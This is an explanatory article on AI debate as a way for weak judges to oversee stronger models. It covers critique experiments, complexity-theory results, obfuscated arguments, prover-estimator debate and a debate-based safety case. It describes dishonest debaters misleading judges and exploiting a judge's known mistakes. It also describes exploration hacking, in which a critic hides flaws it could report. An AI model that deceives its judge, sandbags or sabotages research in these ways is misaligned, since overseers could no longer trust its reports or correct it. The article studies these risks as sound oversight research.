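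Two of the experiments did test people who had no answer key. Saunders and colleagues had contractors write summaries with deliberately hidden flaws, and asked other contractors to find as many problems as they could. Those working alone found the planted flaws 27% of the time, and those who saw eight model-written critiques found them 45% of the time, still less than half. The critiques did not noticeably make the contractors' own criticisms less accurate, as 71% were valid with help and 73% without. But the contractors could do this task unaided, usually in ten minutes or less, so the result is weak evidence about judges who could not.

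The contractors who worked with CriticGPT were closer to that position, since the model found more bugs than they did. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Their reviews caught about as many serious problems as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviews that contractors wrote without help had fewer still, so the contractors using CriticGPT had removed some of its bad objections and let others through. McAleese and colleagues did not report invented bugs separately from trivial complaints, so it is unclear how often a contractor accepted a false claim.

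## Is this the same claim as "checking is easier than solving" in complexity theory?

The claim that "checking is easier than answering" is appealing partly because a similar statement has a precise meaning in computer science. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and most researchers believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues also use complexity theory to explain why debate might let a weak judge supervise strong debaters. But a result about problems in general doesn't predict how accurately a particular language model will check an answer.

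### P and NP

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the solving time grows with the size of the input. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than n^k for an input of size n and some fixed number k. Theorists define "quickly" this way. Sorting a list is in P. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

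Factoring is a familiar example. Factoring 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions to reach 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers hundreds of digits long, and online encryption depends on this.

Strictly, P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" A question is in NP if every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of evidence that a fast procedure can confirm. Here the witness is 89. NP does not require a witness for a "no".

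Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the witness. The open question is whether NP contains any other problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different, which many experts had seen as a step towards an answer. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96%.

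### What a complexity claim is about

A claim that checking is easier than solving differs from a measured accuracy difference in almost every respect:

| | Complexity claim | Measured accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The best possible procedures for solving and checking a whole class of problems | One generator and one verifier, each with a particular prompt |
| Size of the questions | Inputs that grow without limit | The questions in the test |
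| Difficulty | The worst case at each size | The average over the test |
| Quality of checking | Exact | Often wrong |
| What it counts | Time or memory | Correct answers and verdicts |

The difference in size matters. Until October 2026, many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the worst-case time to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, even 1.01^n. OpenAI refuted it in the same week.

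Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search. So a major discovery about how hard a problem is may make no difference to any instance that anyone will try to solve.

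### Sudoku is easy to check, but small models gained nothing

Song and colleagues tested models on Sudoku, where complexity theory seems to imply a large gap between solving and checking. If grids can be any size, solving them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, while checking a completed grid is quick. The researchers used 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with one solution. To check an answer, a model has to confirm that the answer keeps the given numbers and that each of the four rows, columns and blocks contains the numbers 1 to 4. The models could reason in writing when solving and when checking.

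| Qwen-2 model | Answers correct | GV-Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | +0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | +16.99 |

The largest model raised its accuracy from about 9% to about 26% by filtering its own answers. Models of similar size from the Qwen-1.5 and Llama 3.1 families also improved substantially. The smaller models gained essentially nothing, although two of them had gained from checking their own answers in grade-school mathematics, where checking is not so obviously easier than solving.

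Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained a lot of mathematics being checked but very little Sudoku. On this view, a program that already has the right procedure can easily check a grid, but a language model has to carry out the procedure reliably from a written description. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

The smaller models' low accuracy may also have contributed. Filtering can't help on a puzzle if the model has produced no right answers to it, and the 7-billion-parameter model was right only about once in 50 attempts. Its near-zero gap is therefore weaker evidence of poor checking than it would be on a task the model solved more often.

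The 17-point gap for the largest model doesn't confirm the complexity claim either. Only 288 completed grids of this size exist, so a simple program can solve any of the puzzles by trying every grid. The theoretical difference between solving and checking appears only as the grids grow, and all the grids here are the same size.

A gap can also appear where solving is easy by any theoretical standard. Grade-school math problems take a few additions and multiplications, which a computer does instantly once someone has set them up, yet most of the models gained from checking their answers. A proof that P equals NP would not change these measurements.

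In complexity theory, checking is never harder than solving, because the checker can always solve the problem again. This part of the claim needs no conjecture, but it can still fail for language models, because a model asked for a verdict may not solve the problem again. That is how Bandyopadhyay's models could answer questions about a passage more accurately than they judged their own answers to the same questions.

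### What the debate theorem proves

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to ask how much a judge could supervise in principle. They replace the human judge with H, a procedure that runs in polynomial time and answers yes or no, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Alice tries to get a "yes" from the judge and Bob tries to get a "no". The problems the judge can settle then depend on who gets to speak:

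| Who speaks about question q | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) is "yes" | P |
| Alice | For some statement x, H(q, x) is "yes" | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | For some x, whatever Bob replies (y), H(q, x, y) is "yes" | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob in turn, with the number of turns growing polynomially | Alice has a winning answer to everything Bob might say | PSPACE |

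PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, and theorists believe it includes much more, such as working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which a debate played perfectly by both sides gives the right answer.

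For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then picks which half to examine next.

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 15, which really contains two.
2. Alice claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, which contains only 13.
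3. Alice claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob picks 14 to 15, which contains none.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob picks 15.

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. A false total can't be the sum of two true counts, so Alice must tell a new lie at every step, and the last lie is about a single number. If Alice had given the true total and kept telling the truth, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

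Doubling the range adds only one step. For numbers up to 2^100, the judge has to check 100 additions and test one number for primality, while a direct count would mean testing about 10^30 numbers. The judge doesn't need to know how to count primes efficiently, or even roughly how many there are. This result about the judge's workload shows that a question can be far too large for a judge to answer, or to check from a single written solution, and still reduce to something the judge can settle.

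The theorem doesn't show that Bob's job is feasible. To pick the right half, Bob needs to know how many primes each half contains, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for n-bit numbers. Suppose Alice can count the primes in any range, but Bob can manage only ranges of about a billion numbers. Starting from a range of 2^100 numbers, Bob would guess about 70 times before reaching a range he can count. If Alice puts the whole error in one half each time, Bob's chance of picking that half every time is about 1 in 10^21. Evenly matched debaters can face a similar problem when an obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither can feasibly find.

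The judge must also be exact. There are 31 primes below 128. Suppose a judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers but believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice can claim 32 primes and, at every split, give the right count for the half without 91 and one too many for the half with it. Bob correctly picks the false half every time, arrives at 91, and loses. High average accuracy therefore can't replace the exact judge in the theorem, because a debater who knows the judge's mistakes can steer the argument towards them.

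The theorem also lets us choose a different judge for each problem. In practice the judge is whichever person or model is available, and the debaters have to find arguments that suit it. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their more modest hope is that debate could be limited by the models' ability and our ability to train them, rather than by the judge's feedback.

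### How little the judge has to read

A judge that runs in polynomial time could still have a great deal to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge can inspect, including bits of the original question, and still decide a debate correctly.

Their main method is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. They treat the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, most of which take two bits and produce one. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads only about log₂(m) bits to identify the gate Bob picked, plus three for Alice's claimed output and the two inputs. For a million gates, this comes to 23 bits.

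The same method works on the judge's reasoning. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out all the steps the judge would have taken to decide the debate, and Bob points to a mistake or accepts the result. If Bob points to a mistake, the judge only has to check that step instead of carrying out the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that debate can settle essentially any problem in PSPACE with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size.

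They say that for a million-bit input, the judge needs to query only around 20 bits, however complex the problem. But 20 is only the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit of the input. That minimum would fall by at most three bits if the judge could choose what to read at random and be wrong up to a third of the time. How many bits are enough depends on the size of the judge's original computation. If that computation needs n² gates for an input of n bits, the formula gives 43 bits for a million-bit input, which is still a tiny amount of reading.

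But the number of bits is a poor measure of human effort. The judge has to know how the circuit is wired to tell whether the disputed step is correct, and nobody has a comparable description of how a person judges an essay or a research plan. The binary search program is an unusually favourable case, because the dispute comes down to a single sum. In a less formal dispute, the judge may need a lot of background to understand the one sentence in dispute.

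The proof also gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and Alice may have to write an enormous transcript so that the judge can read a few bits of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't inspect. They also leave open whether the judge can read as little in debates between real models as the theory predicts.

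### Is verification easy only because we chose easy cases?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking seems easier than solving because people look only at problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve. This gives no reason to think that an AI system's work will be easy to check.

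Wentworth gives an example in which producing is easier than checking. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops running) is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop. But no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

The example compares writing one program with judging all possible programs. An overseer usually has to judge only the program it is given, and a program that prints a word and stops is as easy to check as it is to write. The example would be a problem for oversight only if some particular pieces of work were easy to produce and hard to check.

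Such cases do exist. One reader of the post suggested multiplying two large primes. The person who does this knows that the result has exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the result would have to factor it to be sure. Checking becomes easy if the producer also supplies the two primes. Similarly, the programming newsletter *Computer Things* points out that the producer of a halting program can say how many steps it takes, and a checker can run it for that long. That number may be enormous, so this check isn't always practical.

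An overseer can therefore send back any work that comes without usable evidence. This is a sensible policy for someone commissioning a program, who can ask for a simpler one. It is less helpful when a question has only one right answer and nobody can find a simple argument for it. And a debate judge has to rule on the answers it is given.

The objection is stronger when the producer may be trying to deceive the checker. To confirm that a program is secure, a checker has to establish that every possible attack would fail. This resembles problems in co-NP, the class in which a "no" has a short witness but a "yes" may not. One working attack proves that a program is insecure, but there may be no comparable evidence that a program is secure. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth extended this to everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one partly because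 nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

The usual reply is Leike's point about bugs, that another AI system can do the searching. The debate theorem has the same structure, since the condition "whatever Bob replies" covers every possible objection. If an unlimited Bob has no winning reply, then none exists, but a real Bob with no reply may have missed the flaw. One reader raised this problem in the discussion, asking how repeatedly reporting and repairing faults could ever justify concluding that none remain. The answer depends on how often the critic finds the flaws that exist, which we can't learn from complexity theory.

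A flaw may also be hard to confirm even after someone points it out. In the same discussion, a defender of the slogan asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm once reported. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such cases even if they existed, so a lack of known examples proves little. The defender cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. The defender also suggested looking in fields where the truth eventually comes out. Software is a good place to study the question because the person who finds a security hole can demonstrate the attack to a reader who can't follow the explanation. Philosophical arguments and long-term forecasts can't be checked this way.

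Some of the disagreement comes from confusing "easier" with "easy". In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, thinks verification is generally "easy" in some sense, and that delegating work to AI would be viable if this were true. The claim that checking is easier than solving is weaker. Suppose an expert needs a year to find a proof and a month to check one. Checking is still not easy, but it is twelve times faster, so the expert has a good reason to delegate the search.

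It gives no such reason to a student who can't follow the proof at all. The year and the month are how long the same expert takes to find the proof and to check it, just as a self-gap compares two tasks for the same model. A weaker judge has to be able to do the check itself in the time it has, and the check could be too hard for it even if finding the proof was much harder.

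## What does debate's central claim require of the debaters and the judge?

The central claim of the debate proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, doesn't mention the judge. But a refutation only works if the judge accepts it. Irving and colleagues include the judge when they restate the claim later in their paper, where lying has to be harder than arguing against a lie "given a human judge". For debate to tell wrong answers from right ones in this way, three conditions have to hold:

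1. An opponent as capable as the model that gave a wrong answer can find a flaw in it.
2. The opponent can state the flaw in a form that the judge can check.
3. The judge, who is weaker than both debaters, upholds valid objections more often than invalid ones.

### Finding a flaw and stating it

In competitive debating, a team loses credit for leaving any argument unanswered. The rules of Irving and colleagues' game make the opponent's job easier, because a debater can give ten arguments and lose if one is bad. This rule suits a proof, which fails if any step fails. It is less suitable for a conclusion that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because the conclusion may still hold without one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

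Experiments with human debaters in 2019 showed that knowing the right answer may not be enough to identify a flaw. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably pick the right answer.

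The dishonest debaters often escaped by ignoring questions or pretending not to understand them. Barnes and colleagues responded by limiting each round to a single claim, but this exposed a problem with ambiguity. A debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept could later reinterpret the claim to avoid the opponent's objection. Barnes and colleagues then introduced an early form of cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it may contradict the debater, and a judge can check for a contradiction without understanding much physics.

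A debater may also need more turns than the debate allows. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game in which both debaters know everything, can reveal only true facts, and have N turns each. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them, and the judge will reach the right answer. With fewer turns, the judge may learn nothing about the answer. For example, suppose the question is whether an even number of ten fair coins show heads, and the judge can see only eight of them. Whichever eight the debaters reveal, the chance of an even number is still 50%.

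### Judging an objection

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One debater, Alice, then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who understands none of these terms can still see that Alice has contradicted herself. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably, and they worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

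Their separate assumption that judging debates is easier than debating doesn't establish the third condition, because an easier task can still be too hard for a particular judge. They use this assumption to argue that a model less capable than the debaters could learn to predict the human judge's verdicts, but even a perfect predictor would copy the judge's mistakes.

### A calculation with one objection

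A simplified debate shows how the three conditions combine. A generator gives an answer, a critic makes one objection, and the judge rejects the answer if it upholds the objection. The critic always objects. Let:

- r be the probability that the critic states a valid objection to a wrong answer, so that it has both found a flaw and put it in checkable form
- a be the probability that the judge upholds a valid objection
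- f be the probability that the judge upholds an invalid objection.

When the answer is right, every objection is invalid, so the judge rejects the answer with probability f. When the answer is wrong, the critic makes a valid objection with probability r and an invalid one otherwise. Then:

`chance of rejecting a wrong answer = ra + (1 − r)f`

`chance of rejecting a right answer = f`

`difference = r(a − f)`

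Three cases show how the difference can shrink:

| r | a | f | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 62% | 30% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 34% | 30% | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 69% | 65% | 0.04 |

In the second row, the critic rarely finds the flaw. In the third, the critic is good but the judge can barely tell its valid objections from its invalid ones. Both debates are nearly useless, but the first needs a better critic and the other needs a better judge. A perfect judge would raise the difference in the second row only to 0.10, and a perfect critic would raise it in the third row only to 0.05. If the judge upholds invalid objections more often than valid ones, the difference is negative, and a better critic makes the outcome worse.

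This difference equals T − F, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which determines whether a verifier's gain is positive. All three debates are therefore of some use for filtering answers. If 60% of the answers are right, 73% of those accepted in the first row are right, compared with 61% in the second and 63% in the third.

A positive difference doesn't show that debate helps, because the judge might have done just as well alone. Suppose an unaided judge rejects 17% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a difference of 0.12. That judge would do better by ruling on the objections in the first row, but worse by ruling on those in the other two rows.

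A small difference also slows training, because most verdicts are due to chance. Detecting a difference of 0.04 takes about sixty times as many debates as detecting one of 0.32. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak judge model may reason too poorly about the arguments and give a very noisy training signal.

The calculation leaves out the generator's reply. A good reply to an invalid objection lowers f, and a persuasive reply to a valid one lowers a, so an experimenter should measure both after the reply. The calculation also assumes that invalid objections are equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. If they are more convincing against wrong answers, perhaps because those answers are harder to defend, debate could work better than r(a − f) implies, but it would then reward the critic for false claims.

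### What the critic's verdict tells the judge

If a critic objects to every answer, right or wrong, only the content of its objections can help the judge, not the fact that it objected. This applies to the critic in the 2026 training game by Kenton and colleagues, because it earns reward when the judge rejects an answer.

By contrast, the critic in Elasky and colleagues' proposer–critic debate can agree with the proposer, so its verdict is informative. Suppose a critic approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A judge who understands none of its reasoning can copy its verdicts and accept right answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If the same critic had to object to every answer, this judge could not tell valid objections from invalid ones and would accept right and wrong answers equally often.

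Evidence that models can tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore directly relevant to debates in which the critic is free to agree. If the critic is rewarded for objecting, this ability matters only as far as it helps the critic find and state flaws.

Copying a critic's verdicts is also a poor form of supervision. A judge that does this has no protection if the critic is dishonest or shares the generator's blind spots, and it would lose the benefit of copying if training rewarded the critic for getting answers rejected. If a free critic raises the judge's accuracy in an experiment, that alone doesn't show that the judge can evaluate objections.

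### When neither debater can find the flaw

Sometimes an opponent knows that an answer is wrong but can't show why. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make an *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are false and neither debater knows which ones.

They give a recipe for building one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She chooses another statement, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

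- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since logicians count an if–then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which, because he doesn't know whether A is true.

Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. The number of claims doubles to four, then eight, and exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and Bob's chance of picking the false one is about one in a thousand. This makes r about 0.001 in the one-objection calculation, so the difference is close to zero however good the judge is. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so the argument takes her little effort to make.

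Factoring is a more concrete example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find, although a quick test can prove that it isn't prime. Alice could say that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could use that skill to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle this case, because Bob could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about their physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that resembled honest ones.

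A judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects a flaw, because honest arguments can also be long and a dishonest opponent can claim to suspect a flaw. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around thirty steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest debater. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because if one of 1,024 steps is false, checking a hundred of them will find it only about 10% of the time.

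Bob can still discriminate throughout, since he knows the conclusion is false. Saunders and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which their models' verdicts on summaries were more useful than the models' critiques. Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case, where a model could give perfect verdicts but be almost unable to show the judge a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that the debaters can check themselves. In complexity theory, this reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE or beyond to MA, the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast checker can confirm using random numbers.

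The evidence that obfuscated arguments work in practice is limited. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, the reply was "Not systematically". An expert with more time might have found some of the flaws. Whether AI debaters would learn this strategy in training is a separate question.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to make flaws findable is for Alice to write out every step and the judge to check only the one Bob disputes, as described earlier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this method in a protocol for an honest debater with limited computing power. Alice can't hide a flaw by leaving its details for later, so r is effectively 1.

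"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can always win with only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the problem once, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

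The proof assumes that someone can write out a complete argument of manageable length, with steps that a person could judge. It also assumes that the debaters can predict those judgements accurately. The proof treats human judgement as the standard of truth, which in the simplest version amounts to assuming a = 1 and f = 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly.

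Their second version allows for people who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study as badly flawed. She has to state the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge asks many raters whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

This version also requires that if the probability of each human judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K points. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even with K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples (192 × 150² × ln 100) for a disputed step. The proof requires this number to stay fixed as arguments get longer, but the number can be impractically large.

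### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

Writing everything out gives up one advantage of debate, that debaters can explore just a small part of a huge argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to keep this advantage in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues in the same way until it reaches a small question that human judgement settles.

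Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which implies that the conclusion is false. To score well, Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is badly wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random, it will probably be true, and Bob will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's error will shrink to about one point. Alice now has to find an error instead of Bob, and Bob can use his knowledge that the conclusion is false without knowing where the flaw is.

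But a dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false and be off by only ten percentage points on each. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so an honest Alice also needs a *stable* argument, meaning one where small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If Bob's errors on the subclaims are at most ε, the chance of getting the conclusion wrong must be at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

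ρ is 10 for a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims. It is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, because Bob would have to put a 25% error on every favourable study to overturn the majority. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, the drug claim needs about 64 debates. An argument that depends on ten subclaims at every level needs about 1,000, which is also the number of subclaims at its lowest level. In that case the protocol does no better than checking those subclaims at random, so it offers little help with long proofs in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use computer-checked proofs for mathematics and this protocol for less exact claims.

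They prove that an honest Alice can do well against any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim that could arise. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. An unstable argument therefore loses on average whether or not its conclusion is true. This is safe, but it can make the protocol useless for some questions that both debaters could answer.

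The claim of "not too much more" depends on using few subclaims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The guarantees rely on correct human judgements at the end of the debate, and they concern average rewards, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper changes the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

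### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the agent stays this accurate once in use, and that its remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

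Buhl and colleagues' assumptions about finding flaws include a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and they had prover-estimator debate in mind. They also need evidence against *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A critic might be able to find a serious flaw but never mention it, to keep people from learning about that kind of flaw. In the one-objection calculation, r is how often the critic states a flaw, which could be much lower than how often it is able to state one. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking and call it a major gap.

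Debate also assumes that debaters can state what they know. Some knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiments are promising, may not break down into steps that a judge can check. A debater might also defend a false claim by using a term differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate doesn't include, can expose this inconsistency.

Buhl and colleagues require the judge's systematic errors to stay within a limit. They are less worried about random errors, which should average out during training. These bring a and f closer together, which weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it. A systematic error can reverse the signal on one kind of question without showing up in the average. Suppose a is 0.9 and f is 0.1 on nine tenths of questions, but a is 0.3 and f is 0.6 on the rest. The averages, 0.84 and 0.15, look good. But on the remaining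 tenth, debate rejects right answers more often than wrong ones, so training would reward the wrong ones.

They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish. If a model stands in for the human judge, the developer must also show that its verdicts match the person's closely enough. They conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

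### Which measurements bear on which conditions

| Measured quantity | What it tells us about debate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-gap | Whether an equally capable opponent can sense that an answer is wrong | Whether the opponent can find and state the flaw (r) |
| Cross-capability gap with a weaker verifier | How well the judge does alone, which debate has to improve on | How the judge rules on objections (a and f) |
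| Critic–judge margin | How much a judge could gain by copying a critic that is free to agree | Whether the critic's objections would help if it always had to object |
| Share of wrong answers that a critic rejects with sound reasons | An estimate of r | Whether a judge without an answer key could confirm those reasons |
| Improvement when a judge uses critiques to choose between answers | The combined effect of the critic's objections and the judge's rulings | Whether the critic or the judge is the limiting factor |
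| Share of valid objections that a weaker judge upholds | a | Whether the judge would uphold invalid objections just as often |
| Share of invalid objections that a weaker judge upholds | f | Whether the judge also dismisses valid objections |
| Complexity theorems about debate | What a judge could settle if the theorem's assumptions held | r, a and f for any real debaters and judge |

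## Which measured quantity predicts whether debate helps a weak judge?

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge reached the right answer. Few also measure the debaters' and the judge's abilities separately, so it is hard to tell why debate helped in one setting and failed in another.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported the clearest early success. Two debaters argued about a science-fiction story that they could read and the judge could not. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that really appeared in it. The judge then chose between a right answer and a wrong one:

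| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The debaters' advantage here was access to the story, since the model judges were otherwise about as capable. The judge could also easily check verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations. Their accuracy was therefore limited more by the debaters' ability to make a good case than by their own ability to recognise one.

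Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate again helped all but the weakest judge. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, the benefit mostly disappeared. On these tasks, GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate when judging a debate than when answering alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Debate made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate, and did the same to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

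The debaters' persuasiveness doesn't reliably predict whether debate helps a weak judge. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, with no clear trend on text-only tasks where no text was hidden from the judge.

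### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for a quantity that could predict in advance whether debate would help. They used 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and had to label the answer right or wrong. They compared four conditions:

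- The judge sees only the answer.
- In consultancy, the judge also reads two rounds of the proposer defending it.
- In the opening-only condition, the judge reads the answer and the critic's first statement.
- In full debate, the judge reads two rounds of argument from both the proposer and the critic.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. The gain in the last column is how much higher the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong answers, is with debate than with consultancy. The self-gaps and critic–judge margins are calculated from the error rates they published.

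| Debaters | Judge | Task | Self-gap (accuracy points) | Critic–judge margin (macro-F1 points) | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +15.7 | +19 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +28.4 | +16 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
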